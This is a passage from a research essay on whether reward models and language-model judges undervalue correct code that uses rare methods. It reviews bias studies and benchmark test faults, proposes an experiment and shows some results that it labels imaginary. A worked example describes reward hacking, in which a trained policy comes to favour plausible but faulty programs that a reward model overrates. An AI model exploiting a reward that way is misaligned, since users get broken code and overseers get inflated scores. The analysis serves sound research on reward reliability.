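The researchers collected 200 beginner contest problems for each of five programming languages, with one correct and one faulty human-written solution per problem. They removed all original comments and made one kind of change at a time. The table shows how often GPT-4o accepted the Python programs as correct. The acceptance rates for faulty programs and the differences were calculated from the published accuracy figures.

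| Change to the program | Accepted correct code | Accepted faulty code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 47.8 |
| Comment that says the code is correct | 92.2% | 49.0% | 43.2 |
| Random variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 42.7 |
| Comment that suggests a beginner wrote it | 79.6% | 29.0% | 50.6 |
| Unused function added | 77.7% | 32.8% | 44.9 |
| Comments that describe the wrong task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 43.0 |

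The last column, which measures how well GPT-4o separated correct programs from faulty ones, changed little. The rates at which GPT-4o accepted both kinds of program changed more. Comments that described the wrong task lowered acceptance of correct code by 24.2 points and of faulty code by 19.4. This is close to pure undervaluation, in which a surface feature lowers the scores of good and bad programs by similar amounts.

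The largest fall for correct code was 26.7 points, for GPT-4o on Java programs with misleading comments. The judges had to decide whether the code did what the task required, and comments don't affect that. Some of that fall could be reasonable in a review of overall quality, because misleading comments make a program harder to maintain.

Moon and colleagues replaced each variable name with 24 random letters, which makes a program harder to read and its text much less predictable. Acceptance mostly rose, when it should have fallen if language models penalised unfamiliar text as such. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 73.0% of correct Python programs with random names, compared with 64.2% of the originals, and it also accepted more of the faulty ones. Length may explain part of the effect, since the researchers found that even slightly longer names made judges more lenient.

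In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) found that language-model judges changed their verdicts on the same code when the prompt contained irrelevant cues.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, report a stronger effect of this kind. They gave five general language models a task description and a program, and asked whether the program met the requirement. The programs came from three benchmarks, and each task had a correct reference solution and a faulty version. In the first condition, the model answered only yes or no. In the second, it also had to explain its answer, and in the third, it also had to repair any program it rejected.

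GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval solutions in the simplest condition, 58.5% when it had to explain its judgment and 73.2% when it also had to propose a fix. Across these conditions, the share of faulty programs it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero. Results for the other models varied. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rejections of correct solutions rose from 26.2% to 36.0%, while Mistral Small's fell from 35.9% to 31.1% before rising to 48.8%.

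Jin and Chen sorted the models' explanations for 4,190 false rejections. Of these, 48.2% cited a nonexistent logical error and 14.1% relied on a requirement that the task did not contain. The explanations rarely cited readability or speed. The models mostly rejected code because they misread what it did, not because of its style.

This result is clear evidence that language models can undervalue correct code, but it isn't evidence that they penalize novelty. The rejected programs were the benchmarks' own reference solutions, most of which probably use conventional methods. The 26% rejection rate for these solutions does provide a baseline. If the same judge rejected 30% of correct programs that used rare methods, the difference would be only four percentage points, which would be weak evidence of a bias against novelty.

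### Familiar text

Raters may prefer text that reads the way they expect, and a reward model could learn this preference from them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the raters' preference typicality bias and relate it to established findings in cognitive psychology. They looked for it in datasets of human preferences and, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), found that raters tended to favour responses to which a base model, trained only to continue text, gave a higher probability. This held even for responses matched on correctness, so the preference can't be explained only by predictable responses being right more often.

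This would be a systematic error, so more raters would not remove it. A simple way to represent the bias is to suppose that a response looks to raters as though it were worth

perceived value = quality + a × ln(probability under the base model)

where a is the strength of the bias. Take two correct programs of equal quality, one of them ten times as probable under the base model, and let a be 0.2. The likelier program then looks 0.2 × 2.3 = 0.46 better, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 61 raters in 100 will choose it. A reward model that fits their choices perfectly scores the less likely program 0.46 lower. This is the point that *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* makes about the finding, that a perfectly estimated reward can still contain the raters' bias towards conventional responses.

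*Verbalized Sampling* offers the most direct support for the idea that reward models mark down unfamiliar solutions, and its evidence comes from human judgements. But that evidence is about familiar text, and may not extend to familiar methods. For example, the program that counts pairs uses a rare idea, but a clear comment makes most of its text easy to predict, so a rater who likes predictable text could still rate it highly.

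There is less evidence that trained reward models show the same bias. Fein and colleagues studied a related one, a tendency to reward text that resembles a particular language model's writing. They measured how predictable each of 4,800 responses, written by 24 language models, was to ten Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted the median of the other models' results from each model's result to measure how much more predictable the response was to that model than to the rest. They then correlated this difference with the scores of their five reward models.

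The correlations averaged 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation in the ranking of rewards. Some correlations were positive and others negative, so reward models scored text higher if it resembled some models' writing and lower if it resembled others'. The subtraction removes any predictability common to all the models, so the result doesn't show whether reward models favour conventional text in general, which typicality bias would predict.

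Nik Khah and Bahreini looked for that general preference in short stories and did not find that training increased it. They tested two open families of 7-billion-parameter language models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at successive stages of training, including supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. At each stage, the model judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family.

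When the researchers asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point during training. The estimates are uncertain because there were only ten story prompts, and the researchers calculate that growth of up to about 5 points is still possible for pairs that differ widely in predictability. Before training, OLMo-2's base model already leaned towards the more predictable story by about 2.6 points on an average pair.

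The models' own writing did become more predictable. When scored by a language model from the other family, OLMo-2's stories were 7% to 9% less surprising after training, and Zephyr's were 24% to 25% less surprising. Almost all of this change happened during supervised fine-tuning, before either family was trained on preferences. Raters' typicality bias therefore cannot be the main reason these two families' stories became easier for another model to predict.

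The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a model trained by DPO on biased preferences may learn to write conventional text without learning to choose it when asked for a verdict. Liu, Yao and colleagues explain that a DPO model's implicit reward depends on how much training has changed a response's probability. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked the model a question and recorded its answer, without measuring that change. They also cite a study by Wataoka and others in which language-model judges scored predictable text higher than human raters did, so other judges may well be biased toward conventional text.

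Their experiment also shows how much a judge's preference for unusual text depends on the question. The supervised fine-tuned Zephyr judge chose a scrambled copy of a story over the original 87% of the time when asked which was "more creative", but chose the original 88% of the time when asked which was "better".

### The missing test of rare methods

The studies differ in what did the judging, what it judged and which feature varied:

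| Study | Source of the judgements | Material | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RM-Bench* | Trained reward models | Code, mathematics, chat and safety | Length and Markdown formatting |
| *One Bias After Another* | Trained reward models | Mathematics, general knowledge and chat | Length, expressions of doubt, resemblance to a model's writing |
| *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* | General language models | Code | Comments, variable names, unused functions |
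| *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* | General language models | Code | Correct or faulty program, form of the request |
| *Verbalized Sampling* | Human raters | Preference datasets | Probability under a base model |
| *Is the Judge Its Twin?* | General language models | Short stories | Predictability |

None of these experiments directly tests whether reward models mark down unfamiliar solutions. A direct test would check whether a trained reward model gives correct programs lower scores when they use a rare algorithm than when they solve the same problem with a common one. *RM-Bench* is the only study in the table that tests trained reward models on code, but its style variants change a response's presentation, not its algorithm.

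The indirect evidence also does not establish whether reward models mark down unfamiliar solutions, or by how much. Human raters appear to favour conventional text, which would lower the scores of unusual responses. But random variable names made language-model judges more lenient, and some reward models reward length while others penalise it.

### When a lower average score is justified

Even if a reward model did give unusual programs lower scores on average, the lower scores might be justified, because such programs could be wrong more often. A language model has seen fewer examples of a rare method and may make more mistakes with it. A confused program can also count as rare because nobody else would write it. The fraction program with the misplaced parenthesis was partly an example of this, since Zhang and Shen describe it as a mixture of two correct approaches.

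Nik Khah and Bahreini ran into this problem when they tried to produce pairs of stories that were equally good but differed in predictability. They made some stories less predictable by adding randomness to the model's choice of words, and also looked for natural differences in predictability among ordinary stories. They read eight pairs without knowing which story in each was more predictable. Three of the less predictable stories scored 2 or below out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable stories. They judged the more predictable story better in six pairs.

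They point out that a judge with the same preference might be justified. Eight pairs of stories from one small model, half of them chosen because they were extreme, cannot show how often programs that use rare methods fail, and none of the studies in the table measured that. But the result shows that a preference for predictable responses can come from a correct judgement of their quality.

A numerical example shows why average scores cannot separate the two explanations. Suppose a policy writes 100 programs with a familiar method, of which 80 are correct, and 100 with a rare method, of which 40 are correct. All of them solve the same problem, so their scores are comparable. Three imaginary reward models all give familiar programs a score of 1 if they are correct and 0 if they are faulty, for an average of 0.8. They differ on the rare programs:

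| Reward model | Correct rare programs | Faulty rare programs | Average for rare programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges rare programs perfectly | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Cannot tell correct rare programs from faulty ones | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Judges them well but subtracts 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

The first reward model scores rare programs 0.4 lower on average than familiar ones, although every score is right. The second has the same averages but scores each correct rare program 0.6 too low. The difference shows up only when correct programs are compared with each other, where the gap between familiar and rare methods is zero for the first model, 0.6 for the second and 0.3 for the third.

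The scores for faulty programs show where the gap comes from. The second reward model scores rare faulty programs higher than familiar ones, while the third scores them lower.

A reward model can undervalue correct rare programs even if it makes the best possible use of what it can see. Suppose it notices a promising feature that 90% of correct programs have, but so do 30% of faulty ones. For a familiar program with this feature, the chance of being correct is

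(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.92

For a rare program with the same feature, it is

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.67

A reward model that scored programs by their chance of being correct would therefore score the rare one 0.25 lower on the same evidence. The lower score would be justified, because rare programs with that feature fail more often. But when both programs are correct, they have the same gold label, so the lower score still undervalues the rare one.

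## Testing the claim in code generation

A direct test of the claim needs four facts about the same program: whether it is correct, how often people misjudge it, how rare its method is, and how a reward model scores it. None of the studies discussed so far collected all four. The experiment proposed here would, but any results given for it are imaginary.

### Collecting the programs

The experiment starts with several hundred programming problems that language models solve only some of the time, because it needs both correct and faulty programs for each problem. The problems should be new, since a policy that has memorised a published solution will keep using its method, and a reward model may score that method highly because its training data included it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model the company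 tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks in a widely used public benchmark.

Researchers then sample 200 programs per problem from several models. They need large samples to find rare methods. If 5% of correct programs use a certain method, a sample of 20 correct programs has a 36% chance of not including it. With 100 correct programs, the chance is 0.6%.

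The test should also include solutions written by people, because models may produce too little variety. In tests with *DivAlgo* (2026), a benchmark of algorithmic diversity, models could not reproduce the diversity of human solutions, even when steered towards two representative human approaches.

The next step is to group the programs by method. *DivAlgo* compares algorithms at three levels, including the data structures and the techniques they use. This matters because two programs can both store numbers in a dictionary and use it for different purposes. A language model could propose the groups, and programmers could check a sample of them. A method's rarity then depends on its share of the correct programs for that problem:

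share = correct programs that use the method / all correct programs for the problem

The researchers label the most common method "usual" and any method with a share below 5% "rare". These cut-offs are arbitrary, so the researchers should set them before looking at any scores.

A method can be rare for one problem and common elsewhere. Depth-first search, for example, is a standard technique, but few people would use it to add up a list. The researchers should also count how often each method appears in the reward model's training data. If reward models mark down only methods that are rare in that data, the cause is a lack of training examples, and more varied data might correct the error.

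### Finding out which programs are correct

Each program runs on tests that neither the policies nor the raters see. For each problem, researchers also write a brute-force reference program that tries every possible answer. It is too slow for large inputs but simple enough to trust, so they can compare its output with each candidate's on thousands of small random inputs. This would catch many defects that appear only on rare inputs, such as the mishandled repeats in the `common` function.

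Tests can also reject correct programs. This is especially harmful here because it may happen more often to unusual solutions. Suppose a problem requires any two positions in a sorted list whose numbers add up to a target. For the list [1, 4, 5, 8] and the target 9, positions 0 and 3 are valid, and so are positions 1 and 2. A program that reads the list from left to right and remembers earlier numbers returns 1 and 2. A program that starts at both ends and moves inwards returns 0 and 3. A test that accepts only the first program's output rejects the second program, even though both are correct.

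A checker that accepts any valid answer avoids this mistake:

```python
def valid(nums, target, answer):
    i, j = answer
    return 0 <= i < j < len(nums) and nums[i] + nums[j] == target
```

Two audits by OpenAI show how often tests are faulty in benchmarks where a model must change the code of a real software project and is graded by the tests that came with the original change. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, each reviewed by at least six engineers. It found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description did not mention, so they rejected many working solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested.

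One task asked for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a solution that made the change correctly still failed if it had no function with that name.

OpenAI audited only the tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Faulty tests can cause a model to fail, so they were probably overrepresented among these tasks. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks were faulty.

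OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, this time of all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that the company had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports one person's audit of the full set, which found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests.

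Some of the broken tasks had the opposite fault, with tests so incomplete that an unfinished solution could pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. An experiment therefore needs to check accepted programs as well as rejected ones, and people who audit tests will not always agree.

Contest problems are less exposed to the `get_annotation` kind of error, because their tests usually check only outputs, not names inside the program. But the tests still need correct outputs to compare against. One way to get them is to run several model-written solutions and treat the most common output as correct. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, measured how often that output is wrong. They sampled eight solutions from one model for each of 500 contest problems with known answers, and the most common output was wrong for 5.27% of test inputs.

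Those errors probably cluster in problems that the model misunderstood, so they would affect far fewer correct programs than if they fell independently. With independent errors, a correct program facing 20 tests would pass them all only 34% of the time. Wu and colleagues also checked 150 of their own synthetic tasks by hand and found incorrect test outputs in 12.7%. Nearly all of these errors were empty expected outputs, which they later filtered out automatically.

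Voting is a poor way to label novel solutions even when its average error is low. If most of the sampled programs share a mistake, voting treats their wrong output as correct and rejects a rare correct program. Wu and colleagues found some evidence of shared mistakes. With four votes per problem, accuracy rose from 89.9% to 92.6% when two votes came from a second family of models. The brute-force reference is safer because its output does not depend on what most models do.

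Tests that wrongly reject correct programs would distort the experiment in favour of the claim. Suppose raters judge 100 correct and 100 faulty programs that use a rare method, and misjudge 20% of each. If the tests wrongly reject 20 of the correct programs, the raters will accept about 16 of those 20, and the researchers will count these correct verdicts as mistakes. The raters will wrongly reject the other four, but the researchers will miss these mistakes because the tests rejected the same programs. The measured error rate rises from 20% to 26%, so programs that use the rare method look harder to judge than they are. A reward model trained on the test results would also learn to give these programs lower scores.

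As a last safeguard, programmers would audit a random sample of rejected programs by hand, some using rare methods and some using common ones, without knowing which were which. If they found no correct program among 150 rejected ones that used rare methods, the true share of correct programs among all such rejections would probably be below 2%.

### Measuring difficulty with fresh raters

The researchers next form pairs of one correct and one faulty program for the same problem. Five raters each get ten minutes to decide whether a given program is correct. They may run it on inputs of their own, as the students in Wen and colleagues' study could. No rater sees both programs in a pair, because knowing that one works could influence the verdict on the other. The pair's difficulty is the share of its ten verdicts that disagree with the gold labels.

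These raters should come from the same pool as the people who label the reward model's training data, but should be different people. If the same people did both jobs, a reward model that had learned one person's odd habits would seem to fail on programs that people in general find difficult.

Hard pairs will probably come mostly from hard problems, on which a reward model may do badly for other reasons. To control for this, the researchers should take hard and easy pairs from the same problems wherever they can. They should also record each problem's pass rate, each program's length and average surprisal under a language model, and the share of tests that the faulty program fails. A fault that causes a program to fail only one test in 100 may be hard for anyone to detect, whether or not the program's method is unusual.

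### Two reward models from the same pairs

To find out where the errors come from, researchers would train two copies of the same base model on the same pairs of programs, one using human choices as labels and the other using test results. The training pairs would come from problems not used in the evaluation. Both copies would then rank the programs in each evaluation pair, and researchers would compare the rankings with the gold labels.

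These imaginary results show how to interpret the comparison:

| Labels used in training | Accuracy on easy pairs | Accuracy on hard pairs | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| Test results | 82% | 70% | 12 points |

The copy trained on test results was given no human judgements, so its fall of 12 points reflects difficulty that does not come from raters. The copy trained on human labels falls by 25 points. The additional 13 points are error it learned from those labels, and better raters could remove at most that part of the fall.

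Inherited error could be random or systematic, and a third copy of the reward model would help to separate the two. Researchers would train it on labels from test results, after reversing some at random to match the raters' separate error rates on easy and hard training pairs. If this copy did as badly on the hard pairs as the one trained on human choices, the amount of label error would explain the drop in accuracy. If it did better, the raters' mistakes must have been at least partly systematic.

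### Comparing rare and usual solutions

Testing whether reward models undervalue correct responses that are hard to evaluate requires a different comparison, between two correct programs for the same problem, one that uses the usual method and one that uses a rare method.

Before scoring them, the researchers rewrite both programs in one style, with similar names, comments and layout and no surrounding explanation. They then run the tests again in case the rewriting introduced a bug. Some differences will remain because one algorithm may simply need more code than another. A regression can adjust for them:

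score(rare) − score(usual) = a + b × (extra length) + c × (extra surprise) + chance variation

Here *a* is the difference remaining between programs of equal length and predictability. A negative value means the reward model scores the rare method lower. Both programs solve the same problem, so its difficulty cancels out.

The researchers should report the result with and without the adjustment for surprise. A reward model might give rare methods lower scores because their text is less predictable. In that case, the adjustment would remove the effect that the experiment is meant to measure.

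Reward models use different scales, so the size of *a* means little by itself. Dividing it by the average score gap between correct and faulty programs makes it easier to interpret. If using the rare method lowers the score by 0.4 points and a fault lowers it by 1.6, the penalty for the rare method is a quarter of the penalty for a fault.

The same comparison should be made between faulty programs that use the rare method and faulty programs that use the usual one. This would help distinguish a general bias against the rare method from an inability to tell which programs using it work.

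This part of the experiment needs no raters, only programmers to audit the gold labels. Researchers could run it now on any reward model whose scores they can obtain. Detecting an average penalty of 0.3 standard deviations of the score differences would take about 87 problems with one such comparison each. Raters' verdicts on the same programs would then show whether people also undervalue rare methods.

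### What would support or refute each reading

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The copy trained on human choices is less accurate on hard pairs, but the copy trained on test results is not | The accuracy reading holds, and the error comes from raters |
| Both copies are less accurate on hard pairs, by similar amounts | The accuracy reading holds, but better raters would not help |
| Neither copy is less accurate on hard pairs | The accuracy reading fails |
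| Correct programs that raters often reject score lower than other correct programs for the same problem | The undervaluation reading holds for responses that are hard to evaluate |
| Correct programs with rare methods score lower than correct programs with usual ones | The undervaluation reading holds for novel solutions |
| Correct programs score the same whether or not they are hard to judge or use rare methods | The undervaluation reading fails |
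| Faulty programs that raters often accept score higher than other faulty programs | Reward models overvalue hidden faults |

Several of these results could occur together. A reward model might overvalue programs with hidden faults and also undervalue correct programs that use rare methods. Its pairwise accuracy on hard pairs would then be low for two unrelated reasons, and each would need a different fix.

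### How many pairs and how many hours

For the accuracy reading, the experiment has to detect a difference between two percentages. If a reward model is right on 70% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones, the number of pairs needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4] / (0.7 − 0.6)² = 353

The 1.96 gives the experiment at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. The 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (its power). Detecting a smaller difference takes far more data, such as about 1,370 pairs per group to tell 70% from 65%.

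Two groups of 353 pairs contain 1,412 programs. With five raters per program and ten minutes per verdict, rating them would take about 1,180 hours, and several complications would increase this figure.

Pairs from the same problem tend to be similar, so each one adds less information than a pair from a new problem. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of pairs per problem in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. With four pairs per problem and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.6, which brings the rating time to about 1,880 hours. The actual time should be lower when every problem supplies both hard and easy pairs, because part of what they share cancels out in the comparison.

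The researchers also don't know which pairs are hard until people have rated them. If only a quarter turn out to be hard, people have to rate 1,412 pairs to find 353 hard ones, which takes about 2,350 hours. The researchers could reduce the number of pairs to rate by choosing faulty programs that pass most of the tests, since people are more likely to miss such faults. But the hard group would then contain mainly programs with subtle bugs, and the result might not apply to responses that are hard to evaluate for other reasons.

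Ten verdicts also measure a pair's difficulty only roughly. Suppose raters err 50% of the time on truly hard pairs and 20% of the time on easy ones, with equal numbers of both. If the researchers call a pair hard when at least four of its ten verdicts are wrong, they will put 17% of the hard pairs in the easy group and 12% of the easy pairs in the hard group. A real difference of 10 points then shrinks to about 7, and each group needs about 708 pairs. A statistical model that uses the exact number of wrong verdicts would lose less information than a cut-off.

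Labelling the training data would take additional time. Zhang and Shen built most of their reward model's training data from 7,000 prompts, with one pair for each. At ten minutes per program, one person would need about 2,330 hours to judge 7,000 pairs of programs. Shorter judgements would reduce that time, but the raters who label the training data would then work under different conditions from the raters who measure difficulty.

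Refuting the accuracy reading takes more data than supporting it. With 353 pairs per group, accuracy could really be about 7 percentage points lower on hard pairs even if the observed difference were zero. Ruling out a drop of more than 5 points would take roughly 690 pairs per group.

Comparing the two trained copies requires fewer pairs because both copies rank the same ones. If they ranked 25% of the hard pairs and 15% of the easy ones differently, about 306 pairs per group would be enough to detect 10 points of inherited error. A sample large enough for the main comparison would therefore usually be large enough for this one too.

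### What Themis can supply

Existing benchmarks could provide some of the programs and gold labels. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) introduces the broadest one for code, Themis-CodeRewardBench, which has about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight programming languages. Each pair tests one of five qualities: correctness, speed, memory use, readability or security. The paper tests 45 existing reward models and six new ones with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

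Athene-RM-70B was the most accurate existing model overall, at 81.2%, while the largest Themis model reached 91.8%. Part of this lead may come from training data that resembled the test data. Paul and colleagues used the same pipeline to collect code changes for both, although they took them from different projects and periods. Most existing models did much better on correctness than on other qualities. Athene-RM-70B, for example, was 87.7% accurate on correctness but 67.1% on speed.

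Accuracy on correctness varied greatly with the origin of the faulty program:

| Origin of the pairs | Number of pairs | Nemotron-70B | Skywork-V2-8B | Themis-RM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs that people inserted into HumanEval solutions | 628 | 98.6% | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| Contest programs before and after repair (RunBugRun) | 2,430 | 88.1% | 84.9% | 92.0% |
| Bug fixes from public software projects | 825 | 75.8% | 77.5% | 93.2% |
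| Model-written programs that pass most but not all tests | 37 | 56.8% | 37.8% | 89.2% |

The last row is the most relevant to hidden faults. It suggests that most reward models cannot reliably detect a program that almost works, but it covers only 37 pairs, so the standard error is about 8 points, and neither Nemotron's result nor Skywork's is clearly different from guessing.

The near-perfect results in the first row contrast with *RM-Bench*, which took its problems from the same collection but found that no 2024 reward model exceeded 60.5% on code pairs of the same style. The two tests used different reward models and different kinds of bugs. People inserted the bugs in Themis into working programs, while the bugs in *RM-Bench* were GPT-4o's own mistakes. An experiment that relied on inserted bugs could therefore make reward models look much more accurate than they are on the programs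 they score in training.

Paul and colleagues also ran a test similar to the first steps of the proposed experiment. For each contest problem, they collected 40 solutions in each of three languages from several open models, ran the solutions on tests, and measured how well the reward models' scores correlated with the results. On Python, the median correlation was 0.50 for the largest Themis model and 0.39 for Skywork-V2-8B, but only 0.13 for Athene-RM-70B. Athene's correlation was close to zero in the other two languages. It usually scored a repaired program above its broken version, but it could hardly rank programs that different models had written independently.

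Their results allow a rough comparison between human and test labels. CodeScaler-8B is a reward model trained on test results, while Skywork-V2-8B is a general-purpose reward model of the same size. They judged correctness almost equally well, with 87.4% and 87.3% accuracy. On Python programs that researchers had altered to mislead a judge, CodeScaler was right 75.4% of the time and Skywork 57.7%. Training on test results may therefore help most when code is misleading. But the two models differ in more than the source of their labels, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to human error.

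Themis lacks the human verdicts under a fixed time limit that the proposed experiment needs, so it can't show which of its pairs people find hard. It also has no labels for rare methods. Most of its correctness pairs contain two versions of one program, which normally use the same algorithm. Some of its speed pairs contain two working programs with different algorithms, but one is faster, so a reward model may be right to score them differently. Researchers could still hire raters to judge about 700 of the correctness pairs, which would test the accuracy reading on dozens of reward models without training a new one.

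### Choosing pairs on which reward models disagree

Rater time is the main expense, and much of it would go to pairs that both copies of the reward model rank the same way. Such pairs cannot show which copy is more accurate. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, describe a way to select more informative ones. They put the scores of two reward models, A and B, on a common scale and look for responses x and y to the same prompt that give the largest value of

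|[A(x) − A(y)] − [B(x) − B(y)]|

If A scores the two programs 0.7 and 0.4 while B scores them 0.3 and 0.6, the value is 0.6. If both models score x higher than y by the same amount, the value is zero.

Luo and colleagues applied this to ten reward models and 1,000 prompts, some of them about programming. For each of the 45 pairings of reward models, they selected the ten response pairs with the largest values. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, then judged which response was better in each of these 450 pairs. The resulting ranking of the reward models differed substantially from that of an established benchmark.

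Tests supply the gold labels in the proposed experiment, so measuring difficulty on fewer pairs is what would save rater time. If the two trained copies ranked a quarter of the pairs differently, raters would need about 290 hours to judge those pairs, instead of 1,180 hours for all 706. Exactly one copy is right on each of these disputed pairs. If the copy trained on test results is right more often on the ones raters find hard than on the ones they find easy, the other copy has probably learned the raters' mistakes.

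Accuracy on pairs where reward models disagree does not measure their accuracy in general. The ten reward models in the study by Luo and colleagues agreed with the judge between 24.9% and 91.6% of the time. Their average, 49.9%, had to be close to 50% because when two models choose different responses, one must be wrong.

This selection also leaves out every pair that both copies get wrong, and those pairs may contain the faults that are hard to detect regardless of where the training labels come from. A compromise is to rate all the pairs on which the copies disagree and a random fifth of the rest, counting each pair in that fifth five times in the analysis. This would take about 470 hours and give less precise estimates than rating all 706 pairs, but the estimates would include the mistakes that both copies make.

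## What the errors do to the trained model

The direction of a reward model's error often matters more than its size. A policy trained on the scores learns to produce a fault more often if the reward model overvalues it, and stops producing a solution if the reward model undervalues it. Pairwise accuracy does not distinguish between these two errors.

### Three solutions to one problem

Suppose the starting model answers a programming problem in one of three ways. It writes a correct program with the usual method 60% of the time, a correct program with a novel method 10% of the time, and a plausible program with a hidden fault 30% of the time. The reward model scores these programs 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9.

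Applying the formula for the ideal policy under the KL penalty, with β at 0.2, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100% gives this result:

| Solution | Start | Score | exp(score / 0.2) | Start × exp(score / 0.2) | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual and correct | 60% | 0.8 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 54% |
| Novel and correct | 10% | 0.3 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 0.7% |
| Plausible but wrong | 30% | 0.9 | 90.0 | 27.0 | 45% |

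The average score rises from 0.78 to 0.84, but the share of correct programs falls from 70% to 55%. This is reward hacking, even though the reward model scores the wrong program only 0.1 higher than the usual correct one.

To separate the effects of the two errors, suppose both correct programs should score 0.8 and the wrong one should score 0.4. The reward model then scores the novel solution 0.5 too low and the wrong program 0.5 too high.

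| Error in the scores | Novel and correct | Wrong | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Novel solution 0.5 too low | 1.3% | 6.3% | 93.7% |
| Wrong solution 0.5 too high | 8.4% | 41.4% | 58.6% |
| Both | 0.7% | 44.8% | 55.2% |

Undervaluation alone lowers correctness by less than 1 percentage point, because the policy switches to the usual method, which also works, while overvaluation alone lowers it by 36 points. Doubling the undervaluation to 1.0 would lower correctness by less than another 0.1 points, since the policy already almost never produces the novel solution. Doubling the overvaluation would lower correctness to about 10%.

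Undervaluing a novel method does much more harm when it is the only one that works. Suppose the starting model solves a harder problem 10% of the time, always with a novel method, and its other programs are wrong and score 0.4. If the reward model correctly scores the novel solution 0.8, the ideal policy solves the problem 45% of the time. If the reward model scores it 0.3, the ideal policy solves the problem 6% of the time, less often than before training.

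### How probability moves during training

The formula gives the end point of ideal training, which real training may not reach. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed the path towards it under policy gradient, the family of algorithms that includes PPO. Each response has a logit, a number that determines its probability relative to the others. In the simplest case, where the responses have no features in common and there is no KL penalty,

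rate of change of a response's logit = its probability × (its score − the policy's average score)

The average score in the three-solution example starts at 0.78, so the usual solution's logit rises at a rate of 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 and the wrong solution's logit rises at 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.036. The novel solution's logit falls at a rate of 0.048.

Shang and colleagues conclude that some errors do little harm. A response that scores below the policy's average generally gains no probability, so how far below it scores makes little difference. The exception is a response with the highest true reward, which the policy needs to learn. Errors on responses that the starting policy almost never produces also have little effect, at least over limited training.

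Other errors can even help. In one of their simulations, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and the rest had −1. When the policy started out much more likely to produce the mediocre response than the best one, training on the true rewards made it concentrate on the mediocre response and stall. When the researchers wrongly gave the mediocre response a reward of −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

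The reverse error slows learning, because training can keep making a bad response with a middling score more likely for a long time, even if the best response scores higher. Shang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once. When the model earned half a point for each instruction, it sometimes learned to follow only the easier one, but it could learn both when it earned a point only for following both.

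Their theory covers simplified policies with a single prompt and exact gradients, so it cannot precisely predict how a real language model will behave. It does show that novel solutions can become rare even when the reward model makes no scoring errors. If a policy mostly uses an adequate standard method, training may reinforce that method before the policy has tried a better but rarer one often enough to learn it. If a policy loses unusual solutions during training, that is therefore weak evidence that its reward model undervalued them.

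### Scattered errors and repeated ones

Much of the evidence on the direction of errors comes from training with automatic checkers, which pass or fail each response. A false positive passes a wrong response, which is a form of overvaluation, and a false negative fails a correct one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes a simple model in which both kinds of error do equal damage. If a checker's errors depend only on whether the response is correct, they multiply the training signal by

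J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

A checker that passes 30% of wrong responses and fails 10% of correct ones has a J of 0.6, as does one that passes 10% of wrong responses and fails 30% of correct ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses J to measure how far a checker is from random guessing. In the paper's model, correct responses receive more reward on average than wrong ones as long as J is above zero, so the policy learns in the right direction, but more slowly.

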